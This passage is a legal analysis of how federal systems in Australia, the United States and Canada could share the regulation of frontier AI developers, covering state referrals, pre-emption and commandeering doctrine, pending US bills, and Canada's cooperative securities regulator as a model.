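Each referring state could pass a short Act along these lines:

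> **1. Text reference.** The State refers to the Commonwealth Parliament the regulation of persons who train AI models with more than 10^26 operations, but only so far as needed to enact a law substantially in the form of the bill tabled in this Parliament.
> **2. Amendment reference.** The State also refers the safety and security of AI models trained above the threshold in that law, but only for laws that expressly amend that law.
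> **3. Matters outside the references.** The references do not cover land use, water, electricity, or a public service's use of a model that someone else trained.
> **4. State agencies.** The references cover a State agency that trains a model, but not a law that would impair the State's capacity to function as a government.
> **5. Ending a reference.** The Governor may end either reference by proclamation after 12 months' notice.
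> **6. Effect of ending a reference.** (a) If only the amendment reference ends, the national law continues in the State with its current wording.
> (b) If the text reference ends, the same wording applies as State law for two years, and a State regulator takes over existing licences, investigations and halt orders.

The national Act would then extend clause 1A to every other developer in a referring state, so it could cover the partnership's closed warehouse from the start of training.

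| Clause | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Text reference | Separate state copies drift apart, as the Companies Acts did. The clause also avoids the court and prosecution problems in *Re Wakim* and *Hughes*, because the result is a Commonwealth law |
| 2. Amendment reference | The Commonwealth cannot update the rules for the referred developers, or uses the referral to support a separate AI law |
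| 3. Matters outside the references | An argument about coal or planning prevents agreement on safety |
| 4. State agencies | A state refuses to join because it fears losing control of its hospitals |
| 5. Ending a reference | A state refuses to join because it fears it could never leave, or leaves so suddenly that nobody can prepare |
| 6. What happens next | Developers have no duties after a state leaves, or old orders become open to challenge, as happened after *Re Wakim* |

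Clause 3 limits only the referral. The Commonwealth could still regulate a data centre company's electricity under its corporations power, just as the limits in the company law referral did not stop Work Choices. A state that wanted more protection would need a political promise from the Commonwealth.

The voting rule for amendments belongs in an agreement between the governments. If it were in the referral Act, a developer facing a halt order could ask a court to set the order aside on the ground that ministers had not voted correctly. The agreement could require the Commonwealth to publish each draft amendment and wait 21 days, and allow any four states to block it. The Commonwealth could make urgent amendments immediately, but they would expire after 12 months unless ministers approved them. The agreement should also make one Commonwealth minister responsible for the regulator and require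 the regulator to report to every parliament each year, so that ministers could not blame one another for inaction as they did under the companies scheme of the 1980s.

If New South Wales joined and Queensland did not, the partnership could move its warehouse from Sydney to Brisbane. Clause 1A would still cover its online or interstate sales, so Queensland would need its own Act only to regulate the training inside the closed facility. That Act could apply the national text to developers the Commonwealth law does not cover and let a state official license them. A Queensland court would hear any prosecution.

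## Working with the American states or overriding them

Australia's governments have to cooperate because the Commonwealth lacks power over some developers. Congress has less need for the states' cooperation because its commerce power probably covers nearly all frontier training. But the states have prosecutors and inspectors that a new federal regulator would lack, and California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws. Congress may want to use those officials or displace those laws, and the Constitution limits how it can do either.

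### Orders that Congress cannot give a state

In the 1980s only three states accepted the country's low-level radioactive waste. In 1985 Congress passed an Act to make every state arrange disposal for its own waste. A state that had not done so by 1996 would have to take ownership of the waste and pay for any resulting harm. In *New York v. United States* (1992) the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order a state to legislate. A state could avoid ownership only by regulating waste as Congress directed, and Congress had no power to impose either option. Justice O'Connor wrote that voters would blame state officials for a programme that federal officials had designed.

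Congress cannot bypass a state's legislature and give orders directly to the state's officers either. A 1993 Act required local police chiefs and sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers until a federal system was ready. Two sheriffs sued, and in *Printz v. United States* (1997) the Court ruled for them, five to four, even though the task was temporary and fairly simple.

*Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) concerned a federal Act that forbade states to authorise betting on sport. New Jersey repealed part of its own betting ban, and the sports leagues sued. The Court held that Congress cannot order a state to pass a law or forbid it to pass one. It said that a pre-emption clause, by contrast, must rest on one of Congress's listed powers and be best read as regulating private people or companies, either by restricting them or by giving them a right.

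Under these rulings, Congress could not order every state to create an AI licensing board. It could not make California's Office of Emergency Services check incident reports for the federal regulator, or forbid New York from repealing its frontier AI law.

### Conditional pre-emption

Congress may let each state choose between regulating to a federal standard and leaving the work to federal officials. A 1977 Act on strip mining let a state run its own permit system if its rules met federal minimum standards. Otherwise the Interior Department regulated the mines. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court found no breach of the Tenth Amendment, because the standards bound mine operators and the federal government would bear the whole cost if Virginia did nothing.

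*FERC v. Mississippi* (1982) upheld a more intrusive scheme, an energy Act that required state utility commissions to hold hearings on federal proposals, such as higher prices at peak times, although they could reject every one. The majority reasoned that Congress could have taken over the regulation of private utilities completely, so it could let the states continue regulating them on condition that they considered the proposals. Justice O'Connor, dissenting in part, replied that no state could realistically stop regulating its power companies. The decision still stands, but a drafter should prefer the mining model, because it lets a state decline to take part without having to do anything.

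An AI version could read:

> **State programmes.**
> (a) A State may apply to license and evaluate developers headquartered in the State.
> (b) The regulator must approve the programme if its rules are at least as strict as this Act and the State has enough qualified staff.
> (c) In a State without an approved programme, the regulator applies this Act itself.
> (d) Only the regulator may issue halt orders.

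A mine stays in one state, but a developer can split a training run between data centres in Texas and Ohio. Paragraph (a) therefore bases jurisdiction on where the developer has its headquarters, so that each developer deals with one licensing body. Few states could meet the staffing test in paragraph (b), because people who can evaluate frontier models are scarce and expensive to hire.

More than 20 states already inspect private workplaces under federally approved plans of this kind. In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), the Court held that a state without an approved plan could not enforce its own worker safety rules on an issue that a federal standard covered. The same approach would let Congress keep state AI rules consistent without giving any state an order.

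### Paying the states

Congress can also attach conditions to federal money. South Dakota let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, and Congress withheld 5 per cent of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Court upheld the condition, seven to two, and set out the limits on such conditions:

- The spending must serve the general welfare.
- Congress must state the condition clearly, so that a state knows what it is accepting.
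- The condition must relate to the purpose of the money.
- The condition must not require the state to violate the Constitution.
- The financial pressure must not amount to compulsion.

The last limit had little effect until the 2012 health insurance case, *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*. Congress had told states to extend Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, or risk losing all their existing Medicaid funds. Seven justices found this coercive. Chief Justice Roberts noted that South Dakota had stood to lose less than half of one per cent of its budget, whereas a typical state risked losing more than 10 per cent under the Medicaid threat. The Court did not say where between those figures a threat becomes coercive.

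Congress could safely offer a state $20 million to set up an AI incident team, on condition that the team uses the federal reporting form. Threatening to withhold a state's highway money unless it repeals an AI law would probably be unconstitutional, because highway safety has little to do with AI audits.

### Volunteers and compacts

*Printz* forbids only compelling state officials to enforce a federal law, so they may do so voluntarily if state law lets them. The main frontier bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), lets a state attorney general opt in to receive assessment reports and sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The state must normally notify the US Attorney General, who may intervene. If the federal government brings its own case, the state's case on the same violation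 has to wait. Only the federal government can issue emergency orders to halt a model.

States can also make agreements with one another, called compacts. Article I, section 10 of the Constitution requires Congress to consent to them, but the Supreme Court has read that requirement narrowly since *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893). In *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), it upheld a tax compact that Congress had never approved, because the compact gave the states no powers beyond those they had individually and let each of them withdraw.

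California, New York and Illinois could therefore probably agree without Congress's approval to run a joint incident reporting website and accept the same audits. If Congress consented to a compact on a suitable subject, the compact would become federal law under *Cuyler v. Adams* (1981), and a member state could not override it with an ordinary statute. That would make the arrangement more durable, but the terms should cover withdrawal, because in *New York v. New Jersey* (2023) the Court allowed New Jersey to leave a port policing compact that did not mention withdrawal.

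### Could Congress simply freeze state AI laws?

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The provision was addressed directly to the states ("no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce"), and many critics called it commandeering.

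In *Moratoria After Murphy*, Yale law student Riggs argues that Congress could validly pass such a moratorium. Riggs first points out that the wording does not decide whether a moratorium is valid. The Airline Deregulation Act also specifies what states "may not enact or enforce", yet the Supreme Court approved it in *Murphy* because it gives airlines a right to operate subject only to federal rules.

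Riggs also argues that Congress need not regulate an industry before it can displace state law. A federal statute can create a right without any regulatory scheme, as the Civil Rights Act of 1866 did when it gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts. Courts also strike down some state laws that burden interstate trade even when Congress has not legislated. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), for example, the Supreme Court rejected Illinois's rule on truck mudguards. Riggs reasons that if the Constitution can displace a state law without putting a federal rule in its place, Congress can too.

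A moratorium raises another difficulty because it stops new laws but leaves old ones in force. Suppose California bans students from using AI to write essays, Congress then passes a moratorium, and Montana tries to copy California's ban. Students in Montana could use AI for their essays and students in California could not, so Congress would not have given Americans a right to do anything in particular. Riggs answers that the moratorium gives them a right not to be subject to a certain kind of state law. The Constitution's protection of religion works similarly. It protects a Catholic from a law that singles out her religion, though it doesn't let her break the speed limit to reach Mass.

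The best objection to this answer is that it makes *Murphy* too easy to avoid, because Congress could describe almost any ban on state regulation as a private right to be free of that regulation. The Court said that every form of pre-emption rests on a federal law that regulates private conduct, but a bare moratorium neither requires nor forbids any conduct by developers. The airlines, by contrast, still had to follow federal safety rules.

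Riggs probably has the better argument for most laws on private developers. The gambling Act in *Murphy* gave nobody any freedom, whereas a moratorium would protect developers from penalties. Congress has also protected people in some states but not others before. In 1998 it barred new state taxes on internet access and for years let states with existing taxes keep collecting them. The Supreme Court has not tested that law against *Murphy*.

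His argument is much weaker for laws about a state's own use of AI. If Ohio barred its welfare office from using a chatbot, a moratorium blocking that ban would free only a state agency. The moratorium would be hard to read as conferring a private right, and it would interfere with how Ohio runs its government.

### Laws that bind developers

Congress can avoid most of this argument by imposing federal duties on developers. The illustrative bill requires them to report incidents and accept evaluation. If Congress added that developers need not meet additional state duties on those subjects, the law as a whole would regulate private companies, as *Murphy* requires. Riggs would allow pre-emption without federal duties, but he thinks broad pre-emption without a federal standard would be bad policy.

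If the Act did not mention state law, courts would displace a state rule only if it conflicted with the Act or if Congress had meant federal law alone to govern the subject. If the Act allowed 15 days for an incident report, New York's 72-hour deadline would probably survive, because a developer could meet both deadlines by reporting within three days. A state rule requiring developers to keep the incident secret from federal officials would not survive, because they could not obey both laws.

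Proposals in Congress moved in this direction during 2026. The White House's March framework sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have frozen state AI laws for three years and made the most powerful frontier laboratories open up their models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze and predicted that technology companies would use it to challenge state measures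 generally in court.

Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the bill's tiers of obligations. Every developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to publish a report on the model and report critical incidents. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo annual audits. The largest companies would have to let federally licensed private evaluators assess them continuously. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

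Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI, apply general laws and control their own purchases. Trahan's office says the section is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois, but the word "new" makes it uncertain whether the section covers them. A developer could read "new" to mean any duty beyond the federal Act, while a state could read it to mean only duties created later. A drafter who wants to displace existing statutes should name them.

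Section 9 also covers more developers than the rest of the bill. It protects any organisation that builds, trains or owns an AI model, even if the model is too small for the federal duties to apply. For those smaller developers the section works like a moratorium with no end date, so the objection to Riggs's argument could come up again in a lawsuit. Congress could avoid this by protecting only the developers it regulates.

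In November 2026, Democrats won majorities in both houses of the Congress that meets in January 2027. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would change section 9 to "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him.

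The table compares the likely effects of the two versions. Trahan had not released the full text of the floor version by the end of November.

| State rule | July text | Floor version |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 72-hour incident report | Displaced, if "new" covers existing laws | Survives if the federal deadline is longer |
| Illinois's annual independent audit | Displaced, on the same condition | Survives if it is stricter than the federal audit |
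| A future state order to halt training | Not clearly within the three areas, but a court could find a conflict with federal emergency orders | The same |
| A limit on how hospitals use chatbots | Survives | Survives |

A floor creates its own disputes, because it is not always easy to judge which rule is more protective. For example, a state might require a two-line report within a day, while the federal law requires a full analysis within two weeks. The Act could let the federal regulator decide such questions, or require developers to comply with both rules unless that is impossible.

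None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records only the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

### Why an executive order cannot do this

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 without waiting for Congress. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for the money left over after building networks under BEAD, a federal broadband programme.

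An executive order cannot itself displace a state law. Article VI of the Constitution makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials, and it binds other people only if a statute or the Constitution lets the President bind them. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to follow an International Court of Justice ruling about foreign prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the memorandum did not override Texas's procedural rules, because neither Congress nor a treaty had given him that power.

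A federal agency can override state law by regulation if Congress has authorised it to. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on 1 July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a less formal measure, a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. A policy statement only explains how an agency reads the law, and a court can disagree. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the Commission that it had no authority to pre-empt state law.

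The funding condition has a similar weakness. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the order, argues that Congress must authorise conditions on federal grants. The conditions must also be clear and relate to the purpose of the programme. The order's stated basis for that relationship is AI services that need fast networks. A state would answer that Congress created the programme in 2021 to connect homes and businesses, and never told states that accepting the money might restrict their AI laws.

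### The argument from interstate commerce

The Justice Department can still ask a court to strike down a state law under the Constitution. Courts infer from the Commerce Clause a rule, called the dormant Commerce Clause, that states may not discriminate against interstate trade or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. The administration argues that differing state AI laws break up a national market and let one state regulate developers in the others.

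*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument difficult. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in those states faced the cost of rebuilding their barns. All nine justices refused to adopt a rule that would invalidate nearly every state law with large effects outside the state.

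The farmers also argued that the burden on trade clearly outweighed the local benefit, which is the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). They lost five to four, but six justices wanted to keep some form of the *Pike* test, and five thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. Justice Barrett, one of those five, voted against the farmers because she did not think a court could weigh their costs against California's moral interest in animal welfare. An AI developer's lawyers would try to show that the benefits of a state safety law are small and easier to measure than that moral interest.

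The Harvard essay replies that modern companies can adapt their products to each state. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal court struck down a New York law on adult websites because publishers could not tell who was in New York. Companies can now locate their users and switch features on or off, and the Supreme Court took account of such changes when it upheld a Texas age-check law in 2025.

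That reply is persuasive for rules on what a chatbot may show a user, but less so for rules on training, because a developer normally trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily make a separate version for New York. The burden also depends on what the state requires. If a state requires a published safety framework, a developer can use most of the same text everywhere. If New York required its own licence before anyone trained a frontier model in Texas, the challenge would be much stronger.

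Congress can end this dispute because it can authorize states to burden interstate trade. In *Prudential Insurance v. Benjamin* (1946), the Court upheld a South Carolina tax that fell only on out-of-state insurers, because Congress had chosen to leave insurance to the states. A federal statute that set minimum standards and clearly approved stricter state AI laws could therefore defeat both the pre-emption and commerce arguments.

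No court has yet ruled on the administration's theory in a case about a frontier AI law. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but in May the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court had ruled. In Minnesota, xAI challenged a ban on technology that creates fake nude images, and the department supported the company (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The company has appealed, but its case is about free speech, so the ruling may not address interstate commerce.

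The Justice Department has merged the AI task force it announced in January into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which also handles crime involving AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

Political pressure has had a more visible effect in Utah. HB 286, a bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In a February letter, the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force. Fiefia has since unseated a state senator, and Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that he plans to bring the proposal back.

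### Cooperation that starts with the states

States can reduce the patchwork without Congress by copying one another. Fiefia, who co-chairs a national task force of state lawmakers working on AI policy, used California's compute and revenue thresholds and its deadline for incident reports in his bill. This copying is a form of mirror law, and the state laws could diverge as Australia's Companies Acts did. But mirror law can work well for a long time. Every state has adopted most of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales and lending, and businesses trade across the country on largely common terms.

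California's SB 53 goes a step further and lets federal rules replace part of its own. The process has three steps:

1. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be at least substantially equivalent to California's, and it must aim to deal with catastrophic risk.
2. A developer tells the Office that it will follow the federal standard instead.
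3. While the developer meets the federal standard, California treats it as complying with the state's reporting rules. If the developer fails to meet it, it breaks California law.

The federal standard does not have to require reports to California. A federal guidance document can qualify even if the federal government cannot enforce it. California would then be making voluntary federal guidance binding on developers that chose to follow it. If the federal standard later became weaker, the Office would have to cancel the designation.

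This arrangement avoids commandeering because California offers it voluntarily, and it lets the state keep its own penalties. A developer would follow one set of reporting rules instead of two. This matters most in the first days after an incident, when the same engineers have to contain the damage and write the reports.

The benefit covers only incident reports. The developer would still have to publish the safety framework that California requires and send the state its summaries of risks from internal use. A designation by California would not change New York's 72-hour deadline or Illinois's annual audit. The federal and California definitions of an incident might also differ, so a company would need to check whether another state's law still required it to report an event it could leave out of its federal report.

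State officials could reduce these differences by accepting one another's forms and audits, with or without a compact. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said the industry wanted a consistent national approach, not pre-emption for its own sake. EPIC's Alan Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. State cooperation could partly meet both demands, but only in the states that join. Ohio's attorney general, for example, cannot enforce California's act, although people in Ohio can read the safety frameworks that developers publish to comply with it.

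## What Canada's cooperative securities regulator shows

A full Canadian AI scheme would probably need provincial laws as well as a federal one, because Parliament has limited power over how businesses operate within a province. Canadian governments designed such a scheme for securities after the Supreme Court rejected a federal securities bill in 2011. The Court approved the design in 2018, but the project stopped in 2021.

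### One regulator under two sets of laws

The Cooperative Capital Markets Regulatory System separated daily business from national risk, as the Court had suggested in 2011. The Government of Canada's *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Cooperative Capital Markets Regulatory System* (2014) sets out its main parts:

- **A uniform provincial act.** Each participating province would pass the same text on matters such as registering dealers, informing investors and taking over companies.
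- **A federal act.** Parliament would legislate for the whole country, but only on systemic risk, national data collection and criminal offences.
- **A common regulator.** Both levels of government would delegate powers to one authority, with an independent board, a tribunal, a head office in Toronto and an office in every participating province.
- **A council of ministers.** The federal finance minister and one minister from each participating province or territory would oversee the regulator.

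Ontario, British Columbia, Saskatchewan and New Brunswick signed the agreement with the federal government in August 2014. Prince Edward Island and Yukon joined later. To meet Yukon's needs, the ministers promised each participating territory its own office, which nobody could move without the territory's approval, according to the Government of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2015). Quebec, Alberta and Manitoba stayed out. Quebec and Alberta opposed the scheme in court, and Manitoba opposed the federal act. Nova Scotia and Newfoundland and Labrador were not members when the Supreme Court ruled.

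The agreement gave extra voting weight to "major" provinces, meaning members that produced at least 10 per cent of the country's financial services output. Ontario and British Columbia qualified at the start, and Alberta and Quebec would have qualified if they had joined.

| Decision | Votes required on the council |
|---|---|
| Propose a change to the uniform provincial act | At least half of all ministers, including the minister from every major province |
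| Propose a change to the federal act | None, but the federal minister must consult the others |
| Ask the board to reconsider a regulation | At least half of all ministers, including one from a major province or the federal minister |
| Reject a regulation that the board has reconsidered | At least half of all ministers, including most of the group formed by the major provinces and the federal government |

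If the council did nothing within a set period, a regulation counted as approved.

There were seven members in 2018, so "at least half" meant four votes. Ontario or British Columbia could each block a proposed change to the uniform act on its own, but the federal minister could not. No single government could reject a regulation, but Ontario, British Columbia and two smaller members could together reject one that the regulator had made under the federal act, even if the federal minister supported it.

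### Quebec's challenge

In July 2015 Quebec's government asked its Court of Appeal whether the Constitution allowed the scheme, and whether the draft federal act exceeded Parliament's general power over trade. Four of the five judges ruled against the scheme in 2017.

The judges' first reason was that the council would limit the provincial parliaments' power to legislate. They read the agreement as requiring a participating province to pass every amendment the council approved, and no others. Their second reason was that some provinces could in effect veto federal regulations. Parliament claimed power on the ground that systemic risk needed a national response, and the judges thought a provincial veto contradicted that claim. They accepted that Parliament could legislate on systemic risk, but said the sections giving the council its role in federal regulations would invalidate the whole federal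 act unless Parliament removed them.

Justice Schrager dissented. He thought courts should not rule on the validity of a political agreement that lacked the force of law, and he found nothing wrong with either draft act.

### Why the Supreme Court disagreed

The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously upheld the scheme in November 2018. The Court first considered the wording of the agreement. Under the agreement, the council voted only on proposals to amend a model act, which had no legal force in a province until that province's legislature enacted it. Ministers had promised to use their "best efforts" to persuade their legislatures, so the legislatures could still refuse.

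The Court added that stronger wording would have made no difference. Ministers cannot take away a legislature's power to pass, amend or repeal laws, so a promise to do so would have no legal effect and would not make the rest of the agreement unconstitutional.

Quebec also argued that the provinces were transferring their lawmaking power to the council. The Court had held in 1951 that Parliament and a provincial legislature cannot transfer their exclusive powers to each other. A Canadian province therefore cannot refer a subject to the national parliament, as the Australian states did for company law. But a legislature can let another body make detailed rules under an Act, because it can always withdraw that permission. The council could not change any province's Act, so the 1951 rule did not apply.

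The Court held that the draft federal act fell within the general trade power, after looking at how closely the draft tied each of the regulator's powers to systemic risk. The draft defined systemic risk as a threat to the stability of Canada's financial system that was connected to capital markets and could seriously harm the economy. The regulator could restrict a financial product only if the product could pose such a risk, and it had to consider existing provincial rules first. It could make urgent orders only against a "serious and immediate" systemic risk. Unlike the 2011 bill, the draft contained no rules on registering dealers or on routine disclosure to investors.

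Manitoba had argued that "systemic risk" was too vague, and that Parliament should act only in urgent cases that clearly required uniform national rules. The Court did not limit Parliament to urgent cases. It also accepted the council's role in approving federal regulations. If Parliament has power over a subject, it can let a body that includes provincial ministers approve the regulations.

The Quebec judges had a more realistic view than the Supreme Court of how the scheme would work. A government with a majority can usually get its bills passed, and the Supreme Court itself expected participating provinces to find it necessary to adopt the council's amendments. But the Quebec judges' approach would have cast doubt on many ordinary agreements between governments, because ministers often promise to seek legislation. The Supreme Court's rule is easier to apply, since a judge has to decide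 only the agreement's legal effect.

### Why a valid scheme was also fragile

The scheme was valid because it left every legislature free to change its laws, but this freedom also made the scheme unreliable. The Court relied on its 1991 decision in a dispute about welfare funding. In 1967 the federal government had agreed to pay about half of British Columbia's eligible welfare costs, and the agreement could be changed only by mutual consent or after a year's notice. Parliament later limited how fast these payments to richer provinces could grow. British Columbia objected, but the Court held unanimously that the agreement could not stop Parliament from changing the law.

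Promises in an AI agreement would have the same weakness. Under the securities agreement, the federal government would have compensated provinces that lost revenue by joining. If the federal government similarly promised to pay for a province's AI evaluators, a later Parliament could cut the money. A government can still owe damages for breaking a contract. In *Wells v Newfoundland* (1999), a utilities commissioner whose job the legislature had abolished could sue for breach of contract, but he could not get the job back.

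A province can easily delay before the common regulator opens, because its own commission is still working, but leaving afterwards is difficult. A member of the securities scheme could withdraw on six months' notice, but it lost its council vote as soon as it gave notice, and it would have had to rebuild the commission it had dissolved. The Court recognised this difficulty but treated it as irrelevant to the legal question.

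The securities scheme fell behind schedule. The agreement called for every participating legislature to pass its act by 30 June 2015, so that the regulator could open that autumn. When the Court ruled more than three years later, the federal act was still a draft, and the governments had not even published a draft of the law that would create the regulator.

Daly (2018), in *Parliamentary Sovereignty and Intergovernmental Agreements*, wrote that the ruling had cleared the way "(at last)" for a national regulator. In its more cautious commentary, Mondaq wrote that the scheme's success would depend mainly on governments' political will. The project stopped in 2021, more likely for political reasons than legal ones, since the Court had already removed the constitutional objection. The agreement had no penalty for delay, and two of the four major provinces had stayed out of the scheme and opposed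 it.

### Applying the design to AI

The illustrative bill divides responsibilities similarly. The federal act would deal with catastrophic risk and collect national data, while uniform provincial acts would license developers and regulate their daily conduct.

| Duty | Federal act | Uniform provincial act |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before training | None | Checks on the developer's competence, staff and finances |
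| Safety framework | Security and shutdown plans for catastrophic risks | Plans for other serious risks |
| Incident reports | Escaped models, stolen weights and similar dangers | Harm to customers, such as unreliable advice |
| Independent evaluation | Tests for dangerous abilities | Tests for reliability and bias |
| Halt orders | Orders to prevent a catastrophe | Suspension of a licence for other breaches |

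This division moves the weakest part of the Canadian bill, the training licence, to the provinces, whose power over property and civil rights clearly covers the licensing of local businesses. The federal act can then limit its powers with a definition modelled on the one for systemic risk:

> **"Catastrophic AI risk"** means a threat that:
> (a) arises from the training, theft or use of an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations; and
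> (b) could cause the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single event.

Each federal power under the act should apply only "to address a catastrophic AI risk", and the regulator should consider existing provincial rules before adding its own. However, the 2018 ruling supports the act's structure more than its choice of constitutional power. The draft securities act was meant to protect the economy, so the general trade power suited it. An act to prevent deaths should still rely mainly on the criminal law power.

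One regulator could administer both sets of laws, so a developer would send a single report after an incident. The council of ministers could approve general rules but should have no vote on individual halt orders, which may be needed within hours. The governments would also have to decide which provinces count as major. A test based on computing capacity could include Saskatchewan if Bell builds its planned data centre there, although the province has a small share of the national economy.

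### When the developer's province stays out

Suppose the local trading company trains its model in Montréal and sells access to customers in Toronto. Ontario joins the AI scheme, but Quebec does not.

The federal act would still apply in Quebec, so the company would have to report an escaped model, let evaluators test for dangerous abilities and obey a halt order. Ontario could also require a licence before the company sold to customers there. But a province can legislate only for matters within its own borders, so Ontario could not license the training in Montréal. If the company kept the model for its own use, no participating province could regulate it. The same would be true of a Quebec government agency that trained a model for the province's hospitals.

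Quebec might have its own strict licensing law, but if it had none, developers elsewhere could move their training there to avoid a licence. The securities agreement required the common regulator to use its best efforts to negotiate arrangements with provinces that stayed out. An AI regulator could similarly offer to share applications and test results with Quebec, but it could not make Quebec accept.

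This is a realistic problem, because Alberta and Quebec, which both opposed the securities scheme, are home to two of Canada's three national AI institutes. Like the carbon price, the federal act could therefore include a fallback for provinces without an adequate law of their own, in this case a federal licence limited to catastrophic risk. The fallback licence would be easier to challenge than the rest of the act, so the drafter should put it in a separate part that a court could remove.

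### A passport for AI developers

The provinces already have a looser way to coordinate securities regulation. Some provincial commissions have adopted standardised rules on particular subjects. The passport system, as the Supreme Court of Canada explained in 2018, lets a business deal with one principal regulator and gain access to the markets of the other participating provinces. These provinces keep their own regulators but harmonise the laws the business must follow.

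If AI were regulated this way, a developer in Halifax would apply to Nova Scotia's regulator for a licence, and the other participating provinces would accept it. No province would have to dissolve its regulator or give other governments a vote on its proposals. A province could also leave more easily, since it would still have its own law and staff.

The main weakness of a passport is that each province would depend on the others' judgment. If Nova Scotia approved a model after a careless evaluation, people in Ontario would face the same danger as Nova Scotians. A province might also approve applications too readily to attract developers. Smaller provinces would struggle to hire qualified evaluators, although the Canadian AI Safety Institute could test models for all of them. Under a passport alone, nobody would be responsible for noticing when similar incidents in different provinces had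 a common cause.

A federal act on catastrophic risk would fill that last gap, so the best combination is probably that act with a provincial passport for ordinary licences. Parliament should pass the act without waiting for the provinces, rather than putting federal and provincial acts on one timetable, as the securities agreement did.
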